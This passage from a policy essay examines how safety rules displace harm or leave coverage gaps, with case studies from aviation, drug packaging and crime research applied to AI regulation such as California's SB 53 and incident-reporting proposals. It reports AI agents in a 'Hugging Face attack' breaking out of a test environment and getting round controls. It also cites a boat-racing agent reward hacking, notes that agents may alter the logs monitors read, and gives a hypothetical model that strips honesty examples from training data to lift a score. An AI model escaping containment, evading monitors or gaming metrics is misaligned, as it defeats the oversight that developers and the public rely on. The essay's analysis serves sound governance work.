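| DNA screening | Synthetic poliovirus, smallpox DNA | Checks against lists | Coverage gap | Computer tests only | Unmeasured |
| SB 53 and the EU AI Act | Mostly feared disasters | Duties tied to named harms | Coverage gap | Strong, from the wording | Too early to say |
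| Deepfake bans | Swift images, Grok | Bans on images and tools | Substitution; gap for cloned voices | Some movement, size unknown | Probably positive if enforced |

The gates and the OxyContin reformulation probably did more harm than they prevented, while TCAS and chip cards displaced harm but still reduced the total. These four cases are the best documented, and they come from fields where people already kept good records, such as fund flows, flight data, fraud losses and death certificates. Nobody keeps comparable records for most of the AI rules, so the weak evidence that those rules displace harm is only mildly reassuring.

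The table can't show how often rules displace harm. Most of these cases are well known because something went wrong after the rule, and when a rule works, there is no second disaster to investigate. A fairer sample would also include rules that worked.

### Terrain warnings on airliners

Crews sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground or a mountain without realising it is there. Studies in the early 1970s found that a warning device could have prevented many of these crashes, according to the FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000). The FAA required the device on large airliners in December 1974 and on smaller jets in 1978. It left out turboprops because most experts believed these aircraft could climb away more quickly. Later studies found many turboprop crashes that the device could have prevented, and the FAA extended the requirement to turboprops in 1992.

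The early device measured the height above the ground directly below, so it gave little warning of a steep slope ahead. On 20 December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. The plane had the required device, but the warning came too late. The FAA then required a newer system that compares the aircraft's position with a terrain map to detect high ground ahead. Operators had until March 2005 to fit it to existing aircraft.

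Two studies for the FAA, covering crashes from 1985 to 1995, estimated that the newer system could have prevented 95–100% of them. Potter (2006), in *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)*, reports that no US-registered aeroplane equipped with it had crashed in this way. That was only 14 months after the deadline, but an Airbus analysis cited by the Flight Safety Foundation found that the rate of such crashes fell by a factor of seven between 1997 and 2017.

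The warnings are only part of the reason for that. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) puts the crash rate 87% lower on the jets that introduced electronic cockpit displays than on the previous generation, and attributes the drop to the displays and better navigation as well as the warnings. More direct evidence comes from Don Bateman, chief engineer at the manufacturer Honeywell, who told FlightGlobal of more than 30 incidents in which the newer system warned crews in time. Honeywell had an interest in a high count, and some of those crews might have noticed the danger anyway. But if only one in three would otherwise have crashed, the system had already prevented at least ten crashes.

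Worldwide, 42 fatal crashes of this kind still killed 892 people between 2008 and 2017. The 2000 rule didn't cover helicopters, and the NTSB asked the FAA to extend it after one crashed in the Gulf of Mexico with ten people aboard. NBAA, the American business aviation association, says crews can also become frustrated by warnings they consider unnecessary.

The newest problem arises because the terrain warning system relies on satellite navigation, and people now broadcast counterfeit satellite signals near conflict zones. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European aviation regulator, describes false "pull up" alerts that led some crews to climb steeply without coordinating with controllers. The cockpit gives a terrain alert priority over a traffic alert. This is sensible when the terrain alert is correct, but a false one could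 send an aircraft towards another while the traffic warning has lower priority. The bulletin reports no collision, and EASA has so far issued recommendations instead of mandatory orders. Any such collision would be displacement, though it would take many of them to outweigh the crashes prevented.

### Tamper-evident packaging after Tylenol

In 1982 someone put cyanide into capsules of the painkiller Tylenol on shop shelves around Chicago, and seven people died. The FDA issued a packaging rule on 5 November, within weeks of the deaths. The rule required most medicines sold without a prescription to have packaging that would visibly show tampering, as the FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-The-Counter Human Drug Products* (1994) explains. Although the rule was written quickly, it was outcome-based, and manufacturers could choose how to meet it.

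Three more people died from poisoned capsules in 1986 and two in 1991. The capsules were the same kind used in 1982, hard gelatin shells in two halves that anyone could pull apart and refill. In 1989, the FDA required a second protective feature for unsealed capsules. The FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-the-Counter Human Drug Products* (1998) required manufacturers to seal all capsules of this kind, and mentions no deaths after 1991.

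The 1991 deaths show the limits of a safeguard that depends on the customer. The poisoned capsules, sold as the cold remedy Sudafed, were too large and lacked the brand name, and someone had cut the foil on the back of the pack. The victims didn't notice these signs of tampering. The FDA changed its wording from "tamper-resistant" to "tamper-evident" to remind people to look for them.

The amount of tampering the rule prevented is hard to estimate. Smithsonian Magazine's *The 1982 Tylenol Terror Shattered American Consumer Innocence* reports more than 270 incidents in the month after the deaths, so a later fall could partly reflect fading publicity. Annual counts don't show a clear fall anyway. *Product Tampering* (Lance, 1988) reports that the FDA dealt with nearly 1,700 real or hoax cases in 1986. *Tamper Evident Packaging* (Rosette, 1992) estimates about 1,800 possible cases a year, including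 500 serious ones, of which investigators confirmed about 11%, or roughly 55. The FDA itself judged that the 1982 rule reduced the risk "significantly", but it had no comparison group.

The evidence on displacement is better. If the packaging had sent poisoners to other products, deaths from poisoned food and drink should have risen. Logan (1993), in *Product Tampering Crime*, counts at least 14 deaths over about a decade from cyanide in tampered food, drink or drugs. The FDA's figures for capsules add up to 12, so few of the known deaths involved anything else. Neither count would include the victim of a killer who gave up on capsules and poisoned someone at home. That could have happened, since WTKR's *How an unsolved murder mystery changed our pill bottles* (2018) reports that one of the later poisoners killed her husband and another was trying to kill his wife.

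Terrain warnings are therefore the more convincing success. The packaging rule seems to have moved little harm elsewhere, but the FDA took 16 years to deal with the capsule itself.

### How often displacement happens

The best available base rate comes from research on crime. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder to commit. They found displacement in 26% of their observations and the opposite effect in 27%. In this opposite effect, called "diffusion of benefits", crime also falls in places or against targets that the measure didn't cover, perhaps because offenders overestimate its reach.

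An observation here is one check for one kind of displacement, so a single evaluation can supply several. Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives the breakdown:

| What offenders might change | Displacement found | Spillover benefit found |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 36% | 16% |
| Target | 33% | 24% |
| Type of offence | 26% | 16% |
| Place | 23% | 37% |
| Tactics | 22% | 12% |

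In 13 of the studies, Guerette and Bowers could compare displacement to other places with the original reduction in crime. On average, the displacement was smaller, so the measures still reduced crime overall. A later review of measures across larger areas, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, also found that displacement was uncommon.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* calls these figures only a general guide, because many of the evaluations had weak designs and reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement. The 26% is also a share of observations rather than of harm, so a case in which 5% of the crime moved counts the same as one in which 90% did.

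Crime data are a fair guide to substitution by ordinary offenders. When Sweden introduced new identity checks for cheques, cheque fraud fell sharply and researchers found no sign that offenders had switched to other crimes. The data are less useful for online harms. Offenders tend to stay near places they know, but someone looking for a nudification site can reach one in another country as easily as one at home. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also warns that studies can miss displacement when offenders move to crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud. Crime data are also of little use for understanding investors who withdraw their money as a threshold approaches, or safeguards that interfere with each other, because neither involves an offender looking for another target.

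When a new rule targets people who want to get round it, a reasonable first guess is that any particular kind of displacement has a one in four chance of occurring, adjusted up or down for the details of the rule. The chance that at least one kind occurs is higher. If displacement does occur, it will usually cancel only part of the rule's gain.

### When displacement is likely

Four conditions seem to make displacement more likely: persisting demand or an adversary, a close substitute, a visible numerical trigger, and tightly linked parts.

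Persistent demand or an adversary can shift harm to a new method, but only if the rule blocks the old one. Offenders driven by addiction or money are more likely to look for another way than people who took an easy opportunity, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. OxyContin and card fraud fit this well. The syrup traders and the capsule poisoners were adversaries too, but there is little sign that they switched methods because of a rule. They didn't need to, because factories weren't testing and shops still sold capsules that anyone could open. American card thieves could likewise keep copying the magnetic stripe. So when harm doesn't shift to a new method, it can mean that the rule isn't working.

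A substitute is close if people can find it, afford it and use it with skills they already have. The best evidence that close substitutes matter is that the OxyContin reformulation turned out worse where heroin was easy to get. Terrain warnings are at the other extreme, because pilots already want to avoid hitting mountains. Even there, parachuting companies told the FAA in advance that the cost might lead some of them to go back to older, smaller aircraft without turbine engines, and the FAA exempted their flights.

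One condition is **a visible numerical trigger**. The clear examples are the 30% liquidity threshold and the age at which North Carolina's pines attract woodpeckers. A public number isn't enough, though. The 0.10% limit on diethylene glycol caused no rush, because keeping manufacturers under it is what the rule is meant to achieve. A trigger is dangerous when people stand to lose by waiting and avoiding the trigger causes the harm. This condition is the least tested because there are so few examples.

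**Tightly linked parts** explain Überlingen and the false terrain alerts, and they were the pipeline operators' main worry. But this explanation would predict more failures than we see. Airliners have many linked safeguards that rarely conflict, and there is no public record of a pipeline accident caused by the 2021 measures. The explanation is more useful for deciding where to test than for predicting an accident.

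These conditions come largely from the same cases they are meant to explain, so their fit with those cases is weak evidence for them. The crime research gives some independent support to the conditions on demand and substitutes, because it identifies motivation, familiarity with other methods and nearby opportunities as the main predictors. There is no similar body of evidence for the other two conditions. No condition covers diversion of attention, because none of the cases established that it happened.

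### Applying the conditions to AI rules

The AI rules differ a good deal on these conditions:

| AI rule | Demand or adversary | Close substitute | Numerical trigger | Main problem now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake bans | Many users, some determined | Yes | No | Displacement |
| Biological safeguards | Very few people, possibly very determined | Yes, but most need skill | Partly | Coverage gap |
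| Compute threshold | Developers, if duties become expensive | Yes, more efficient training | Yes | Coverage gap that grows |
| Damage threshold | Hardly any | Not applicable | Yes, but hard to aim for | Coverage gap |
| Incident definitions | Developers that would rather not report | Looking less closely | No | Coverage gap |

Deepfake bans are the only rules in this group that already face substantial displacement. The crime evidence suggests that many casual users will give up and that determined ones will move. The effect of the bans then depends on whom the displaced users harm. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calls displacement "malign" when it makes matters worse, such as by shifting harm to more vulnerable victims. A move from MrDeepfakes to 4chan would qualify, even if the number of images fell.

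The lists used in biological safeguards already miss some harmful sequences, even when no one is trying to evade them. Displacement becomes more likely as screening improves, because attackers have more reason to look for an uncertified supplier. A buyer could also try to stay under the federal policy's cut-off of 50 nucleotides. But most alternatives take more skill, and crime research finds that unfamiliar methods put offenders off. An attacker forced onto a harder route may well fail. AI could weaken this protection by supplying the missing skill, which is a good reason to keep safeguards on the models as well as on DNA orders.

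The compute threshold looks most like the 30% liquidity rule, since a developer can calculate in advance whether training a model will take more than 10^26 operations. So far developers have little reason to stay below it, because SB 53's reports and published frameworks cost very little compared with training such a model. Compulsory audits or testing that applied only above the threshold would give them more reason. Even then, avoiding the threshold wouldn't work like a run on a fund, where each investor's exit pushes the others closer to the trigger.

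The more certain problem is that the threshold will fall behind. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. A model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would take 1 × 10^26 in a year and 5 × 10^25 in two. It would then be below the threshold and just as dangerous, even if no one had tried to avoid the law. This coverage gap widens for as long as the threshold stays the same.

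SB 53's damage thresholds are much harder to exploit, because a developer can choose how long to train a model but not how much damage an escaped agent will do. A company might understate the damage afterwards, but the main weakness is still that the thresholds exclude near misses.

Incident definitions also have a coverage gap today, but closing it could cause some displacement. SB 53 already gives developers some reason to assess internal risks less, and a tougher incident rule could also give them reason to monitor less. The reporting deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, so if a report could lead to an emergency shutdown or a lawsuit, the developer would have more reason not to look hard for incidents. This would be a form of anticipation in which developers avoid discovery instead of a numerical threshold.

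Tightly linked parts matter mainly for the proposed shutdown powers, since other services may depend on the model.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. The usual objections to the comparison are that AI is a general-purpose technology, is digital and hard to detect, and develops fast and unpredictably. Hatz replies that a comparison can still be useful where two fields differ, because finding out why a policy won't transfer is itself a lesson. The same applies to comparisons with aircraft, payment cards and drugs, which fail in at least three places.

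The most obvious difference is speed. The FAA took 26 years to get from the first terrain warnings to the version that looks ahead. The older rules could be revised slowly because the hazards stayed the same. Mountains didn't move, and cyanide was as poisonous in 1998 as in 1982. An AI rule revised at that pace would describe models that nobody uses any more. AI rules are therefore likely to develop coverage gaps much faster than the older cases suggest, even when nobody is trying to evade them.

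The cases also differ in whether the withdrawn product can be copied. Pharmacies ran out of the old OxyContin after Purdue stopped shipping it, and people had to find something else, but users had saved copies of Civitai's models of real people before the site deleted them. A ban on a digital tool can make it harder to find but seldom removes it, so the closest substitute is often the same tool on another site.

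The last difference, and the hardest to plan for, is who adapts to the safeguard. In the older cases it was people, namely investors, thieves, traders and drug users. The Hugging Face attack showed that AI agents can also find a way round a safeguard, without any person intending it. False satellite signals can mislead a terrain warning, but they don't come from the terrain. A monitor that reads an agent's logs, by contrast, may depend on records that the agent can change. The long contest over card fraud is therefore probably a better guide to safeguards on agents than the success of terrain warnings.

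## Rule designs that reduce displacement, and what they cost

Most rules regulate a proxy for what rule-makers care about. California's legislators wanted to control dangerous AI models, but nobody can measure danger directly, so SB 53 uses the number of computing operations in training. The money market rules used the 30% threshold as a proxy for a fund running short of cash. People can often adapt to the proxy without making anyone safer.

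*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), calls such a stand-in a proxy. A rule is misspecified when it relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. The term "misspecified" comes from AI research. In 2016 OpenAI trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming it would earn them by finishing the course quickly. The agent scored more by driving in tight circles to collect the same bonuses repeatedly, even though it crashed into other boats and occasionally caught fire.

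### How a proxy and its purpose separate

Adversaries sometimes exploit the difference between a rule's wording and its purpose. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union planned missiles that would enter an orbital path but come down before completing a full orbit. These complied with the treaty's wording and could evade the American early-warning system. This was a case of substitution. The two countries did not agree on a better definition until 1979.

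A proxy can also leave a coverage gap when nobody is trying to evade it. In 1992 Congress required royalties on equipment for making digital copies of music. It expected digital tape recorders to become common, and it left recordings stored on computer drives out of the law's definition. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court ruled that the law did not apply, though it accepted that this would leave the law with little effect. Digital tape recorders never caught on, so within six years the detailed law covered a product that few people owned.

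Other proxies are too broad. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined them so loosely that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it.

Besides missing efficient new models, a compute threshold can cover more and more ordinary ones as computing gets cheaper. According to LawAI's paper, the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

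### Leaving the means to the firm

An outcome-based rule tries to regulate the result itself, as TSA's 2022 rewrite did for pipelines. The main advantage of this approach is that it reduces interaction problems, because an operator knows which security measures would clash with its own equipment. A firm also gains less from substitution if regulators judge the result regardless of the method.

A rule that specifies a result works only if the result appears in time for someone to check it. New Zealand's Building Act of 1991 replaced detailed construction rules with a code that set out how buildings should perform, such as keeping out water. Builders adopted new cladding and untreated timber, and many of the houses leaked and rotted. By the time owners noticed, builders had used the same methods in thousands of other homes. In 2009, PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated the damage at about NZ$11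 billion. Catastrophic AI risks are worse suited to this design, since nobody can inspect the absence of an engineered pandemic. Regulators have to rely on test results, which are again only proxies for safety.

Management-based rules don't require regulators to measure the final result. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, argue that these rules work best where firms differ a lot and the government can't easily measure what the firms achieve. Food safety is one of their examples. An inspector can't test every burger for bacteria, but a factory can work out where contamination enters its own process. These rules should narrow coverage gaps, because the firm has to look for hazards that no legislator has named.

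The best evidence comes from rules on toxic chemicals. During the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to study their use of these chemicals and plan reductions. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, compared those states with the rest using records from about 31,000 factories. Reported releases fell by roughly 30% more at the factories that had to plan, though the difference faded after about six years.

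That is a large effect for a rule about planning, but it covers only reported releases, and factories reported a chemical only if they used more than a set amount. In a later study of Massachusetts, Bennear found that up to 40% of the apparent fall in releases could have come from factories that dropped below this threshold. A factory just under the threshold may still be releasing nearly as much as before.

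Plans can also be worthless. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which required oil companies to write spill response plans. BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico, in force during the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout, listed walruses, which don't live in the Gulf, among the local wildlife. Evidently neither BP nor the regulator had read the plan carefully.

SB 53 has the same weakness. Developers must follow safety frameworks they write themselves, but ARI points out that the law has no systematic way to verify that they do. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California has started to deal with this. According to the Governor of California, one law signed in September 2026 sets up certification for independent verification organisations, and another creates a registry of AI auditors. Officials have until May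 2027 to publish the application procedures. If developers choose and pay the auditors, the auditors will have a reason to be lenient, so the state will need to check their work too.

### Lists that officials can change

Where a rule needs a list or a number, officials can reduce substitution by updating it quickly. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department required a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified two of its chips to comply and sold them there. A year later the department restricted those too, waiving the usual waiting period so that the rule took effect within a week. Commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, quoted in LawAI's paper, warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around the rule, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Her department took a year to respond to Nvidia's changes, but Congress would probably have taken longer.

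Fast updates don't help if the measure has stopped working. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by their theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers improved, officials raised the threshold six times, from 195 million operations a second to 85 billion. But by the late 1990s anyone could link cheap computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. No threshold would have worked by then, yet officials kept the measure until 2006.

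California considered this design for AI and mostly rejected it. SB 1047 would have let a new state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to another analysis (California State Assembly, 2025). In the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes. SB 53 does give Cal OES one power of this kind, which is to designate federal reporting rules that are equivalent to California's or stricter, according to the statute as published by Counsel Stack. LawAI wants the office to be able to add new kinds of reportable incident too.

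Companies find it harder to plan when a regulator can add to a list, and a regulator with that power can usually remove things too. A governor who wanted less regulation could shorten the list without a vote in the legislature.

### Duties on the developer

Applying a duty to the developer instead of the model would remove some of the problems with thresholds. SB 53 requires a report only if the incident involves a frontier model, so the size of OpenAI's internal model matters. LawAI recommends that frontier developers report incidents involving any of their foundation models, including those still in training. A developer would then have to report an incident even if the model that misbehaved was slightly too small to count as a frontier model. The change would also help in the scenario Paz describes, where a firm splits a regulated system into parts that each fall below a threshold.

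LawAI's change still uses training compute as a proxy for capability, because a company becomes a frontier developer by training a model above 10^26 operations. A start-up that trains only small, efficient models would have nothing to report, however capable those models were. Lowering the threshold would bring in such companies along with many harmless ones. LawAI's change is still worth making, because the companies it covers have already trained at least one very large model and can more easily afford the paperwork.

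### Near misses and independent investigators

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

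The FAA responded with a reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and controllers report their own mistakes in confidence, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. If someone files a report within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation. Reports go to NASA because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences.

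The NTSB investigates serious aviation incidents but neither runs nor regulates the aviation system. That independence allowed it to blame the FAA as well as Boeing for the door plug blowout. The FAA has to respond to the NTSB's recommendations but can reject them.

This design addresses coverage gaps most directly, since people can report a danger that no rule mentions. But somebody still has to act on the reports. After a collision at Reagan National Airport killed 67 people in January 2025, the NTSB reviewed encounters between helicopters and airliners there from October 2021 to December 2024. It counted more than 15,000 in which the aircraft came within about a nautical mile of each other with less than 400 feet of vertical separation. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA had the data before the collision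 but did not move the helicopter route until afterward.

AI regulators have copied the duty to report incidents more readily than the investigations that follow. The EU, for example, does not require an independent outside investigation after an incident, according to GovAI. Reporting an incident in the EU is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it doesn't protect the company from sanctions. LawAI suggests that the EU could do more to protect companies that report, as aviation does.

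Protection from penalties would need limits, because a developer may have saved months by skipping a safeguard, whereas a pilot who reports an honest mistake has little to gain from it. Confidentiality would also be harder to provide. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among many thousands, but only a handful of companies could report a very capable model escaping a test, and their competitors might guess which one did.

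### General duties read by purpose

Legislators can also state a rule's purpose and require people to serve it. In 1972 a British committee led by Lord Robens complained that workplace safety law had become a mass of detailed rules written for one hazard at a time. Parliament replaced much of it in 1974 with a general duty on employers to protect their workers as far as was reasonably practicable. Deaths at work fell from 651 in 1974 to fewer than 150 a year in the early 2020s. The general duty can't explain the whole fall, because mining and heavy industry also declined and British regulators still issue many detailed rules.

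A broad duty leaves courts to work out what it covers. The Sherman Act of 1890, the basis of American competition law, has lasted well, but it banned every contract "in restraint of trade", and almost any contract restrains somebody. Businesses waited 21 years, until 1911, for the Supreme Court to read this as a ban on unreasonable restraints only.

The federal law on computer hacking prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization". Read literally, this makes it a crime to share a password against a website's terms. Prosecutors brought several cases of this kind before courts interpreted the wording more narrowly.

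LawAI's paper recommends purpose clauses, which state a rule's aim in its text and direct courts to interpret the rest accordingly. The paper notes that there is little evidence on how well they work. These clauses would also have limited influence on incident reporting, because a company must decide whether to report long before a judge sees the case. The EU's Code of Practice already directs companies to interpret their commitments by purpose, and OpenAI, which signed it, still did not report the RubyGems incident.

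### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

In *Regulating in the Dark* (2012), Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, proposes that major financial laws written in a crisis lapse after several years unless Congress renews them. She argues that Congress writes these laws when it knows least about what went wrong, and often adopts proposals that people had prepared for other reasons. Mistakes then survive because repealing a law takes as much political effort as passing one.

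John Coffee of Columbia University replies in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that an expiry date would help industry undo reform. Banks lobby every year, while the investors and taxpayers who bear the cost of a crash organise only in its immediate aftermath. A law that expires six years later comes up for renewal when the public has stopped paying attention, and opponents can let it lapse by preventing a vote.

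Coffee seems right that industry has the advantage in a quiet year, but a rule can also expire when industry wants to keep it. In 2006 Congress authorised security standards for high-risk chemical plants for a limited time. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend them, and the industry's main trade association supported renewal. The programme lapsed after one senator blocked a quick vote.

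Expiry has worked better at TSA, which can renew its pipeline directive without a vote in Congress. Another option is a compulsory review, which leaves the rule in force if nobody acts. According to LawAI's paper, American agencies often treat such reviews as a formality, but the reviews often work well in other countries.

The timing of a review also matters. A review of the money market gates five years after the SEC adopted them in 2014 would have taken place before any run had tested them. Officials would have had Commissioner Stein's warning and the economists' model, but both were already available when the gates were adopted. A review prompted by new evidence, such as a near miss, is probably more useful than one scheduled by date alone.

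LawAI has also suggested delaying a rule until complying with it is cheap enough. In its example, an export rule would take effect only after officials found that an automated system could identify the AI models covered by the rule, with errors of no more than 1% in either direction and at a cost of $10,000 or less per model. Cheap compliance gives developers less reason to look for a way around the rule. But LawAI concedes that an unsympathetic official could delay the finding, and dangerous models might appear before a cheap enough system exists.

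### Monitoring the whole system

All of these designs can miss harm that moves to a part of the system that regulators aren't watching. Banking regulators learned this in 2008, when banks that each looked safe turned out to hold similar risks. They now monitor the financial system as a whole and make banks hold extra capital when lending grows unusually fast. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Pranav Mehta (2026) proposes something similar for the AI systems that developers use internally. A government coordinator would collect reports in a standard format, send warnings to specialist groups, and calculate three measures for each model.

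One measure estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do. It multiplies the computing used in training by two scores between 0 and 1, one for the model's autonomy and one for its reach, meaning how many users and other systems it can affect. For example, a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations and scored at 0.5 for autonomy and 0.1 for reach has a result of 2 × 10^25. If connecting the model to more of the developer's own systems raises its reach to 0.5, the result rises fivefold to 10^26, and the developer has to add safeguards such as tighter network isolation or an outside audit.

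Another measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, adjusted for their independence and level of access. Under Mehta's provisional weights, an hour through the public interface counts a fifth as much as an hour with full access to the model's internals. The last measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

Mehta wants the safeguards to depend mainly on trends over weeks or months instead of a single cut-off. This addresses anticipation, because a developer gains little by staying just below a number on one day. Regulators could still tighten controls at once if a model crossed a danger threshold they had already announced. That exception seems necessary, though it brings back some of the incentive to stay just below a known threshold.

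The formula has two weaknesses. The first is that a model in an isolated test environment has almost no reach, so its estimated damage is close to zero. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in such an environment until they got out. Mehta provides a small minimum score for very capable models, and the whole measure may depend on how high regulators set that minimum. The second weakness is that the autonomy score is relative to the most autonomous system in the industry. If every developer made its systems twice as autonomous, every score would stay the same, which is a serious flaw in a tool for spotting risks that build up across the industry. Mehta's separate index of how fast capabilities are rising would catch some of these risks.

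Nobody has tried the system. Mehta proposes a voluntary pilot and acknowledges that the two federal agencies it would rely on have no power to demand incident reports. Such a system can also be politically fragile. In finance, the US rules for designating institutions as systemically important became stricter in 2023, and regulators proposed reversing part of the change in 2026.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* raises the more general problem that measures lose their value once people try to score well on them. Replacing each bad test with a better one won't solve this, so the article calls for oversight systems that can detect when their own measures are failing. A simple version would compare a developer's scores with what outside investigators find after incidents. If models with good scores kept causing incidents, regulators would know to distrust the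 scores.

### Redrafting SB 53's definition of an incident

LawAI's amendments to SB 53 combine several of these designs. Under its new definition, a developer would have to report the following events whether or not they harmed anyone:

- unauthorised access to the weights of an unreleased model, or unauthorised changes to or removal of them
- a model getting round its developer's controls
- a cyberattack that a model carries out autonomously
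- damage to critical infrastructure, or disruption of it.

Developers would also report deaths, serious injuries and substantial property damage to which a model materially contributed, if the cause was one of the law's catastrophic risks or automated AI research. A separate clause covers near misses and any other incident the developer considers important for public safety, public health or national security.

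To test the wording, imagine that a company uses one model to prepare training data for the next. The first model is allowed to edit the data and is told to raise the new model's score on a coding test. Over two months it removes most of the examples that teach the new model to admit mistakes, because they lower the score. It keeps honest records. An engineer notices the change a week before release, and the company retrains the new model.

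For comparison, a general duty might require a developer to report any event that a reasonable expert would see as evidence of a serious risk to the public. The table shows how each wording would apply to that incident and to the Hugging Face attack.

| Wording | Hugging Face attack | Invented training-data incident |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 today | Arguable, under the deception clause, and only if a frontier model took part | No |
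| LawAI's list of events | Yes: models got round controls and carried out a cyberattack | Probably not: the model stayed within its permissions |
| LawAI's near-miss clause | Yes | Yes, if the company thinks it important |
| General duty | Yes | Probably, but the company could dispute it |

LawAI's list would have settled the Hugging Face case. An engineer can observe both events, so OpenAI would not have had to judge whether the attack had "materially increased" the risk of a catastrophe. The list helps much less with the invented incident, because it still describes the kinds of failure people had seen by autumn 2026.

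The near-miss clause and the general duty both cover more cases, but the clause relies on the company's own opinion, while the duty relies on a reasonable expert's. Under LawAI's clause, a company that honestly sees nothing important in the missing training examples has no duty to report them. That protects it from being punished for a guess, but a careless company would report less than a careful one. A general duty holds both to the same standard, though it leads to arguments about what a reasonable expert would have thought.

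To discourage developers from looking less closely for incidents, LawAI would require them to maintain reasonable detection procedures. Developers would also have to keep evidence for five years, and Cal OES could demand records and testimony, examine the systems with outside experts, and warn other developers that have the same weakness. Today a developer only has to give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, say whether it involved internal use, and add a short description.

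The main drawback is the number of reports. If a developer runs 50,000 tests of its agents each quarter and a model gets around a control in one of every 500, that company alone would file 100 reports a quarter, most of them about minor failures in contained tests. Legislators could require an individual report only when a model affects something outside the test, and a quarterly summary of the rest. That rule would still have covered the Hugging Face incident.

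### The case for naming harms

LawAI's paper doesn't recommend abandoning proxies. It uses the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's comparison of a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit with an instruction to drive safely. Some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50, but drivers know what the limit requires and the police can prove that someone broke it. A ban on sexual deepfakes has the same advantage over a ban on harmful images, because platforms know roughly what to remove.

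Supporters of narrow laws also say these laws are easier to pass. The R Street Institute's *California’s AI Contradiction* recalls that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of AI systems, and a year later he signed the lighter SB 53. But both bills named catastrophic harms, so the lighter duties probably mattered more than the naming of specific harms. The narrower bill also failed to satisfy its opponents. Albergotti (2025), in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reports OpenAI's warning that legislators could be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation", a reference to California's environmental review law, which critics blame for making housing hard to build.

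The strongest argument for naming harms is that it limits what officials can do with a law. In 2018 Congress let federal agencies exclude suppliers that posed a "supply chain risk". Lawmakers had in mind companies such as Kaspersky and Huawei, which officials feared could help foreign governments spy on the United States. The law covers sabotage and similar acts, but also applies to anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. In 2026 the Defense Department used it against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal appeals court upheld the decision two to one, reading "manipulate" in its broad dictionary sense.

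A LawAI article on the case argues that Congress was concerned with secret tampering, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in its contracts. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Whatever the outcome, the case shows that a few general words added to a law to cover unexpected situations can give officials a power that Congress may not have intended. That is a reason for people who want a general duty for AI to consider how a government they distrust would use it.

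*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and disputes the common belief that rapid technological change calls for equally rapid lawmaking. Waiting to legislate is sound advice where a mistake is easy to correct and existing laws already apply, as with fraud by cloned voice. It is much less persuasive for engineered pathogens, because the evidence lawmakers are waiting for could come only after an epidemic has begun.

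### Combining a list, a catch-all and a review date

Legislators can name specific harms and also write a general duty, as American workplace law has done since 1970. Employers must follow specific standards and must also protect workers from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. When a killer whale at SeaWorld killed a trainer in 2010, no standard dealt with killer whales, so the safety agency used the general duty. The duty covered the unlisted danger, but the agency applied it only after a death, and a federal appeals court didn't uphold the decision until 2014.

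The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a British parliamentary report, also suggests that the two can go together. It identifies ten gaps in AI regulation, starting with the need to define harms and acceptable risks, and includes mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous systems.

For AI incidents, the named list could carry the penalties, since companies can tell what it requires. A catch-all could require companies to report anything else that looks seriously dangerous, with no penalty for an honest misjudgement. That would give officials information without giving them a broad power to punish. At each review, officials would decide whether anything reported under the catch-all belonged on the list, so that it grew in response to near misses instead of disasters.

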